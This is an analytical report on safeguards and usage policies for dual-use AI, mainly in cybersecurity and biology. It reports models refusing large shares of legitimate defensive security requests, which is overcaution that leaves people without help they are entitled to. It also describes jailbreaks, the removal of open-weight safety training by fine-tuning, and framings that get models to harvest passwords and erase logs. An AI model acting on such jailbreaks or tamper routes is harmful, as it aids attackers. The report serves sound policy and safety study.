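# Policy templates and safeguards for dual-use AI

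## What dual use means for general-purpose AI

A technology is dual-use when people can put it to both beneficial and harmful ends, often with no difference in the output itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces a scheme for verified security workers, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code." Vulnerabilities are flaws through which an intruder can get into a computer system or misuse it. A programmer may send this request to repair the flaws, and an intruder may send it to exploit them. Both want the same list of flaws, and a better list is more useful to both.

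The developer of the model cannot tell from the text of the request alone whether the model should answer. The only evidence that the user owns the code is the word "my", which anyone can type. The developer would need to know who is asking, whether they have permission to test the code, and what they will do with the result. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), make the same point about a question on how best to hack a particular network. A criminal or a security professional looking for weak points might ask it. Whether the answer is harmless depends largely on context, which the developer often lacks.

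General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, which makes dual use harder to manage. A narrow model, which does one job such as playing chess or classifying animal species, can also be dual-use. Anderljung and Hazell recount how two researchers in 2021 used a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. But the developer of a drug-discovery tool can assume that most users are chemists, cap the toxicity of its output, and make exceptions for people working on antidotes. Chemists, novelists, bank auditors and teenagers all use a general-purpose model through the same text box, so its developer can infer almost nothing about their purposes from what the model is for.

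Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that make harmful use of a model harder, rarer or easier to detect. Because safeguards work on incomplete information, they make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks, such as a programmer's request for help with a flaw that then stays open. A false negative is a harmful request that a safeguard lets through. Some users cause false negatives deliberately by jailbreaking a model, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an early GovAI overview, that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work.

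Developers can't control how people use an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run and modify the model without supervision. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several models in Meta's open-weight Llama family for under $200.

### The misuse chain and the misuse-use trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell divide the path from a model to a harm into three stages, which they call the misuse chain. First, someone acquires the necessary abilities from an AI model and usually from other sources too, since a toxin design harms nobody until someone gets the ingredients and makes the toxin. The person then acts, and the harm reaches its victims. Finally, there are consequences, such as prosecution, compensation or a change in the rules.

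Society can intervene at each stage. For the vulnerability request, a developer could train a model that is bad at finding flaws, or deny suspicious users access to a capable one. Software makers could find and fix the flaws before an intruder exploits them. Prosecutors could charge the intruder, who in the United States faces up to ten years in prison for unauthorised access to a network.

Controls applied early prevent more misuse, but they also prevent more legitimate use. A model that can't find software flaws can't help an intruder exploit them or a programmer fix them. Prosecution doesn't affect the programmer, because by then the police know what each person did, but it begins only after the break-in. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "misuse-use trade-off" to describe how nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Their shorter companion piece, *Preventing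 Harms From AI Misuse*, gives the example of a rule against any text related to violence, which would also stop a model from discussing a violent novel.

The two authors prefer later controls where those suffice, and most criminal law relies on such controls. They argue for early controls where misuse would do very great harm, where later measures are weak, or where a developer can restrict an ability with little effect on legitimate users. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Defence against them is difficult and retaliation is a terrible remedy, so states try to limit who gets them. The authors reason similarly about chemical weapons, because there are too many possible targets to protect and punishment after an attack comes too late for its victims.

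Their paper also puts the trade-off into an equation, which multiplies four fractions:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

Multiplied out, this is the harm a control prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the control. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives a million requests to find vulnerabilities, of which 1,000 come from intruders, and a filter blocks 90% of the intruders' requests and 1% of everyone else's. It stops 900 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. If blocking a request eliminates all of its harm or benefit, the filter is worth having only when the average misuse does more than about eleven times as much harm as the average legitimate answer does good.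 Petty vandalism of websites may not meet that threshold, but a weapon that could kill thousands would easily meet it, even if the filter were much less accurate.

The equation's main weakness is its inputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. Averages can also be misleading when harm is very uneven. If one misuse in ten thousand is a catastrophe, the average depends almost entirely on a guess about that one case. The equation is still useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who differ over a filter may agree about its accuracy and differ only about how bad the worst case is.

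### Why uplift depends on the date

The last fraction in the equation depends on what people do after a refusal. If one model refuses to help an intruder, they may turn to a search engine, a textbook or another model. If those work just as well, the refusal hasn't prevented any harm. Developers therefore try to estimate uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they already have. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

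A claim of "low uplift" means little unless the developer states what the model was compared with. Bengio and colleagues give internet access without AI as an example of a baseline for an uplift study. They define marginal risk, a closely related idea, as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The two comparisons can give very different results, since a new model may help a novice far more than a search engine does, yet add nothing to what last year's downloadable model offers.

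The baseline also changes quickly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. If only one model can explain a difficult step in breaking into a certain kind of system, its refusal denies an intruder help. A few years later, when a dozen downloadable models can explain the step equally well, the same refusal no longer hinders the intruder but still delays a programmer with a legitimate reason to ask. A description of a software flaw may also become harmless over time, because it is of little use to attackers once owners have repaired the flaw.

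Knowledge that is "harmless" in this sense may still be doing damage, because the word means only that one more refusal would not help. If every developer measures its new model against its competitors' latest releases, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Open-weight releases make that growth permanent because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, no one can take them back.

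### Five current practices

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and others from August 2026, maps what developers now do to keep individuals and groups outside government from using models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers five practices:

- Data filtering acts on the training material, from which the developer removes dangerous content before the model learns from it.
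- Post-training acts on the behaviour of the model after that first stage, for instance through further training to decline harmful requests.
- Monitoring acts on requests and answers while people use the model, often by means of classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag whatever the developer's rules restrict.
- Access control acts on the users, by settling who may use a model and which of its abilities they get, as in trusted access programmes that loosen restrictions for people with a verified identity and purpose.
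- Pre-deployment evaluation acts on the release decision, through tests of what the model can do before the public gets it.

Most of these practices belong to the first stage of the misuse chain, where developers have the most power, but they differ in how selective they are. Data filtering removes knowledge for every user, while monitoring can distinguish between conversations and allows responses between blocking and doing nothing. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes responses proportionate to the concern detected.

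These safeguards also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them, which matters because the baseline for uplift keeps changing. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit safety techniques, rates changes to pre-training data as needing a great deal of computing power and controls at the moment of use as easy to modify. Once an answer has become common knowledge, a developer can relax a classifier that blocks it, but may have to retrain the model to restore knowledge filtered out of the training data. Filtering can also fail, because a user can supply the missing information in the conversation or someone can add it in later training.

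Fewer safeguards are available for open-weight models. A developer cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machine or decide who uses it. The effects of filtering and post-training remain in the downloaded model, but the new owner can train it further and may reverse them. Evaluation before release therefore matters more, and it has to cover what the model could do after hostile modification as well as what it does as released. The *Singapore Consensus* describes rigorously estimating that worst case as an unsolved problem.

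### What is at stake now

In cybersecurity, the benefit is large enough to measure. Since April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and a further 5,500 from scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

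Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and the record on repairs is less impressive. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. On November 2 the ledger held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade report, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. VulnCheck's numbers are therefore good evidence of a repair backlog among open-source maintainers, many of whom have more reports than they can handle, but weak evidence about the programme as a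 whole.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but we would expect roughly the same result if defenders had dealt with the flaws before attackers could exploit them. However, Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

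The benefit in biology is more diffuse. Bengio and colleagues list healthcare and scientific research among the fields where general-purpose AI is already useful, and they note that it can support biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and plants from dangerous organisms and toxins. The risk comes from the same knowledge. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to make biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would give such help, so the developers were acting on a possibility. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that government AI institutes, too, now treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists as a credible concern.

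BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the expert review, reports that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5% of those are fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. These tools are specialised, and using them well takes training. A general-purpose model that could guide a novice through them would supply some of that training, so its uplift depends partly on software that its developer neither made nor controls.

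## Writing the rules: how requests are sorted

Before a developer can train a model to decline harmful requests or build a filter to catch them, someone has to decide which requests are harmful. That decision goes into a usage policy, the written rules for which uses of a model the developer allows, restricts or forbids. Policy writers can sort requests by topic, by the user's apparent purpose, or by the technical substance of the help requested.

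Under a rule about topics, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" counts as cybersecurity and is treated like everything else in that field. Under a rule about purpose, the outcome depends on the word "my". Under a rule about substance, the outcome depends instead on what an attacker or a defender could do with a list of flaws.

### Topic bans

A topic ban is easy to write and needs no judgement about the user. Anthropic chose one in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public built on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that, at launch, the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the block let people in other fields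 start using the model. This is close to the best case for a topic ban, since the worst outcome was extreme and Anthropic had not yet found a narrower rule.

In cybersecurity, topic bans especially hinder defenders, who use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with hacking.

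The overall meaning of a request explains this pattern better than particular words do. When the researchers predicted refusals from a numerical representation of each request's meaning, they scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only attack words and claims of authorisation, they scored 0.57. The models had apparently learned to avoid requests close in meaning to harmful ones, including much defensive work. In effect, they were enforcing a topic ban that their developers may never have written down.

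These models are now about two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The study also included no requests from attackers, so it can't measure how much harm the same caution prevented. But a newer model has drawn the same complaint. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that security researchers found Fable 5 blocking harmless tasks at launch, and that Anthropic's own announcement called its safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

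### Stated purpose

A rule about purpose looks fairer, because purpose separates an intruder from a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but exempts research on systems that users own or have permission to test. This is a sensible condition of service, and the company can enforce it later by suspending an account. The rule is much harder to apply when a request arrives, because the model has only the user's word.

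That word is easy to change. Irregular, an AI security company, points out in its essay *Navigating Dual-Use* that anyone can add a line about testing their own system. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the framing matters. The researchers asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage, collect files that probably contained passwords, and then erase the activity logs. All three models refused when the request began with an openly malicious preamble, and all three complied with the same task when it didn't.

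Honest users can lose out too. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When they reworded the first group to leave out the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Attackers do make these claims, so the association is partly reasonable, but defenders were refused more often when they truthfully mentioned their authorisation.

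An admission of bad intent is therefore good grounds for refusing a request, but a claim of good intent is useful only once somebody has checked it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's scheme for vetted security workers, bans "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access.

### Scoring the substance of a request

Linder and colleagues propose deciding how to handle requests without considering the user's stated purpose. In their framework, published in February 2026, security experts score each request on five dimensions. The UK AI Security Institute partly funded their work.

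| Dimension | What the experts estimate | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the answer would do | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant harm | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much human expertise the answer displays | Non-expert; apprentice (1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10); expert (10 or more) |
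| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make this request or one very like it | Extremely rare; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

The paper illustrates levels of contribution by extending one request. Checking code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security flaws makes a minimal contribution, since an attacker would still have to make use of any flaws found. If the user also wants an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the model also finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it does nearly all the work. The experts judge how much work remains, which may differ from how many steps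 remain, and they base the score on the attack the answer would contribute to most.

The five scores reflect two quantities, an answer's value to attackers and its value to defenders. The value to attackers depends on how much the answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds, which the experts estimate from contribution and complexity, and on the damage a successful attack would do, which is the risk score. The value to defenders depends on how much each answer helps them and how often they need it. Complexity affects both values, because an expert-level answer makes up for missing skill in attackers and defenders alike. Linder and colleagues count attack value one answer at a time but add up defensive value across all users, because they reason that a small fraction of attacks causes most of the harm, whereas the benefits of defence build up over many ordinary requests.

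This leaves out the first fraction in Anderljung and Hazell's equation, the number of misuses for each legitimate use. Linder and colleagues list the frequency of illegitimate requests as a possible sixth dimension. Without it, a request's rarity among legitimate users has to serve as a hint of malice. They admit the hint is weak, because plenty of honest administrative work is also rare.

The paper's example policies run the scores through a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in an answer or a refusal, instead of adding them up. A developer can choose the tests according to how much risk it will tolerate. The strictest of the three example policies uses only two dimensions and allows requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The intermediate and permissive policies use all five dimensions. For a request with meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level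 complexity and significant defensive benefit, the model refuses under the strict policy and answers under the permissive one. Under the intermediate policy, it answers if such requests are quite common among defenders and refuses if they are quite uncommon.

A stricter policy isn't always better at stopping attacks. In one example, a user requests a review of the settings that control how a company's internet addresses work, with suggestions for making them more secure. Experts rated the request as having almost no offensive contribution and significant defensive benefit, but medium risk, so the strict policy refuses it. According to the paper, that policy is likely to block many useful requests. The paper's table also shows the policy refusing a request with low risk and moderate benefit, which the policy as described would allow. Since this confusion arose with only two tests, a policy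 with five needs careful drafting.

The paper supports the framework with worked comparisons rather than error rates measured on real traffic. One comparison involves two requests for help making software start automatically, one on an ordinary Windows computer and the other on a specialised network device. Three established attack classification systems put both requests in the same class. The experts rated the network device request as riskier, more complex and less common in legitimate work, so a policy could treat the two differently. The scores evidently capture distinctions that the older systems miss, but whether decisions based on them would stop more attackers or block fewer defenders remains untested.

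The scoring method also has practical gaps. The experts mostly agreed about contribution but sometimes disagreed about complexity. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and would prefer to take them from usage data. They offer no automatic way to assign scores, which a service with live traffic would need. Because the experts score each request alone, they can also miss harm that builds up over many seemingly minor requests. Linder and colleagues connect this weakness to GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and conclude that developers also need controls that assess requests together.

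### Anthropic's four categories for Fable 5

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 also concern substance, but they sort kinds of activity in advance instead of scoring each request. In a mid-2026 post about the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sets out four categories and gives a reason for each boundary.

Prohibited use covers ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), other malware, sabotage of physical systems such as power and water, and techniques for hiding from security tools. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that the imbalance is smaller for some of them. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but the company prohibits it because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

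High-risk dual use covers the daily work of penetration testers, including developing exploits and moving deeper into a network after getting in. A good test imitates an attack, so these cases depend on who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation, rather than on the substance of the request. Anthropic therefore brings purpose back into the decision, but without taking the user's word for it. On Fable 5, it planned to block these activities until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

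Low-risk dual use covers activities that tend to be defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols for research. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, which means refusing requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

Benign use includes secure coding, repairing known flaws, incident response, education and analyzing malware to see how it works. Blocking any of these is likely to be a mistake. Yet in an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic told users that its filters might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models. Either the policy had changed or the filters couldn't apply it reliably. Malware analysis was also among the tasks that the 2024 models refused most often, which suggests that it is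 hard to separate from malware development in practice.

Anthropic treats looking for a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models or tools can find it. Otherwise, it treats the search as high-risk and tries to block it. The company argues that a general ban would do harm because defenders generally gain more from a vulnerability report than attackers do, but that Anthropic shouldn't give attackers flaws that no other model could have found for them. The claim that defenders gain more is weaker where repairs lag, as they do among the open-source maintainers in VulnCheck's count.

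### Four requests compared

Four requests, described in general terms, show where the approaches agree and differ. Linder and colleagues did not score these exact requests, so the framework's results below are extrapolations from their closest examples.

| Request | Ban on cybersecurity topics | Framework: strict, intermediate and permissive policies | Anthropic's category for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
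| Fix a known security bug | Refuse | Allow under all three | Benign: allow |
| Find a flaw that other tools also find | Refuse | Allow under all three if the risk is low | Low-risk dual use: allow many, block a large fraction |
| Develop an exploit for an authorised test | Refuse | Refuse; depends on defensive benefit; allow | High-risk dual use: block |
| Build ransomware | Refuse | Refuse under all three | Prohibited: block |

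The topic ban stops the ransomware but also blocks three legitimate users. The framework and the four categories both easily separate the bug fix from the ransomware, because the bug fix has almost no use in an attack and the ransomware has almost none in defence.

The search for a common flaw is less certain. An expert who worries that the code might belong to someone else could rate the risk as medium, and the strict policy would then prohibit the request. Under Anthropic's categories the request is acceptable in principle, but it may still fall within the safety margin if its wording doesn't look clearly safe.

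The approaches differ most on the exploit request. Suppose the experts rate its contribution as meaningful, its risk as medium and its complexity as expert-level, and consider it quite common among legitimate users. In the paper's table, the intermediate policy allows a request with those scores if its defensive benefit is significant and refuses it if the benefit is only moderate, so the outcome depends on one disputed rating. The word "authorised" doesn't affect the scores, although it would decide the case under a rule based on stated purpose.

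Anthropic decides whether to provide the exploit by checking who is asking. An unknown user of Fable 5 can't get it, but approved organisations can now use Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models to develop exploits for authorised tests. Irregular places three responses between plain permission and plain refusal: checking who is asking, allowing the request but monitoring the user, and refusing it but continuing to monitor. Linder and colleagues similarly suggest separate policies for different levels of verification.

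Verification doesn't give users access to every category. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a mid-2026 help page for the Opus and Sonnet models, lists ransomware development among the activities that users can't unlock through the ordinary application. Anthropic judges that any use a defender might have for a ransomware sample is too small to matter.

### When the baseline moves

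Which vulnerability-finding requests Anthropic treats as low-risk depends on the baseline of help that other models already provide. If a rival loosens its safeguards, Anthropic can move the same help into the low-risk category, and its own model then becomes part of the baseline for everyone else. Companies could become steadily more permissive as they follow one another.

The reply is that blocking freely available help protects nobody and slows defenders down. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have given attackers something new if it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it.

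Events in June 2026 tested the company's commitment to this reasoning. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

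Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it accepted more false alarms during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Under the baseline argument, Anthropic could have left the behaviour alone, but that argument wasn't enough to keep the behaviour available, so the ratchet isn't automatic.

Within a month, however, Anthropic loosened a related rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes the safeguards as the same as Fable 5's, except that users at all access levels may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The model still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic predicts that the filters will intervene about 85% less often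 than on Fable 5.

Rivals' leniency doesn't fully explain the change. According to the same announcement, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains far behind at exploiting them. A model that good presumably finds some flaws that other widely available models miss, and Fable 5's rules would have put those in the high-risk category. Anthropic seems to have relied more on the balance of benefit, since people who search source code are more often defenders. Whatever the reason for the change, Opus 5 is itself widely available, so other developers can now point to it to justify loosening their own rules.

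The objection has less force against the rest of Anthropic's scheme. Ransomware stays prohibited no matter how many other models will write it, because that rule depends on the balance between attackers and defenders. Exploit development stays blocked for unknown users because they haven't shown authorisation. If a developer applies the baseline test only to work that favours defence, permissive rivals can loosen its rules only for that work.

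The reply also depends on what counts as freely available. Refusing help that an open-weight model provides equally well achieves little. A rival's hosted model is different because its owner could later tighten the safeguards. Several models in Anthropic's June comparison were its own earlier releases, which it could also restrict. Two models that find the same flaw may also differ in usefulness. Anthropic's jailbreak scale gives output a lower score if an expert must sift through it for the few results that work, and a weaker model in the baseline should be marked down in the same way.

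A fixed standard would avoid the ratchet but create a different problem. Linder and colleagues measure complexity by human experience, so a rival's new release can't lower the score. But an answer that takes ten years of expertise would still count as expert-level even after every free model could give it, and a policy that relied heavily on the score would keep blocking defenders for no gain.

Irregular suggests a better way to move the baseline, which is to loosen permissions as defenders repair flaws, whatever rival companies do. For example, a developer might refuse to write exploits for a newly public flaw but allow them for older flaws that most owners should have patched.

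## Limits trained into the model

The most direct way for a developer to apply its usage policy is to train the model to follow it. Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and it picks up whatever knowledge the text contains, dangerous or not. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge and teaches it when to refuse.

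*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI taught its o1 and o3 models to handle risky requests. The developers gave a model each request together with the written policy for that kind of request, and recorded its reasoning and answer. They discarded the unsafe answers and trained the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, without the policy. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Under refusal training, the score depends on whether the model refused when it should have.

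When a model is trained to either answer a request in full or refuse it, a small change in wording can change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the technical specifications needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. The model answered in full when the question was worded neutrally and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although the information requested was the same.

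Choosing only between answering fully and refusing works badly for dual-use requests because the danger often depends on how detailed the answer is. An overview of how car thieves operate helps owners protect their cars, while exact instructions for defeating a particular lock mostly help thieves. In biology, a policy writer limited to these two options must either ban whole subjects, such as virology, or accept that some answers will be dangerous.

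### Safe completions

OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. In the first step of post-training, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance without operational detail where the policy restricts a subject, and otherwise declines while suggesting something safer. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer with a simple formula:

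r = h × s

Here r is the reward, h is helpfulness and s is safety. Both h and s run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets s = 0, and borderline answers fall in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The invented scores below show how the formula would rank five answers to one borderline request.

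| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

When the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a policy-compliance score, a bare refusal earns almost nothing, so training encourages the model to say as much as it safely can. But a response that mildly violates the policy can still score highest if it is helpful enough. Whether the model stays within the policy therefore depends on how heavily the grader penalizes small violations.

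OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to fit the new method. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a crime, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. This is close to the "offensive action contribution" that Linder and colleagues score in their framework. As under Anthropic's rules, a stated plan to hurt someone is still grounds for refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

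Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety training. They also compared two released models, the refusal-trained o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained on safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. An automated grader marked every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

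| Type of prompt | Controlled experiment: effect of safe completions | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safe answers up 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, more helpful by over 1 point | Safe answers up 10 percentage points, more helpful |

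The controlled column is better evidence about the method. Its most important result is the gain in safety on dual-use prompts, where refusal training had been weakest. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts means less than it seems to, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score, so a model that adds safety advice or a legal alternative scores higher almost automatically.

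Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated grader. In the controlled experiment, on 2,000 prompts focused on illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

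Most of the 620 biology prompts could have drawn out dangerous detail, while some only looked risky. In the controlled experiment, the two methods were equally safe, but safe completions were about half a point more helpful. Safe completions therefore gave biologists more help without reducing safety, which a topic ban can't do. Unsafe answers also became less severe between the released models. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers on these prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

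OpenAI built the method into GPT-5. Anthropic had described a related preference earlier in 2025, in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic preferred answers that were both within policy and more helpful, but the report gave no explicit formula for combining the two.

Safe completions leave two problems unsolved. The reward, like the scores in Linder and colleagues' framework, covers one exchange at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over several exchanges. And although the method makes not knowing who is asking less of a problem, some professionals need the detail it leaves out. A general explanation is of little use to a penetration tester who needs a working exploit.

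### Which safeguards travel with an open-weight model

A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model or decide who uses them. The only technical safeguards that reliably come with the download are therefore changes to the model's parameters that alter what it tends to do or what it knows.

A model's new owner can easily undo changes to its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on text of their choice. This is probably because post-training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, so a little more training can bring them back. Most techniques designed to resist such tampering failed within a few hundred training steps. Safe completions also come from post-training, so there is little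 reason to expect them to last longer than refusals.

Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and this can remove a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

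### Removing dangerous material before training

Later training cannot uncover what a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter was meant to keep the models ignorant of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It first checked the training documents against a list of keywords that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents, and more than 90% passed. A classifier then read the documents that contained at least two of the keywords, to separate risky texts from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed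 every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training.

The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, but found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the harder test, and their scores in other subjects didn't fall.

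The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them.

That is a large relative improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run it could probably run a longer one. They suspect that good training text is harder to obtain than computing power, because the harmless test set and its documents cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle seems more serious in biology, where dangerous expertise is scarce, than in cybersecurity, where researchers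 routinely publish flaws and working exploits.

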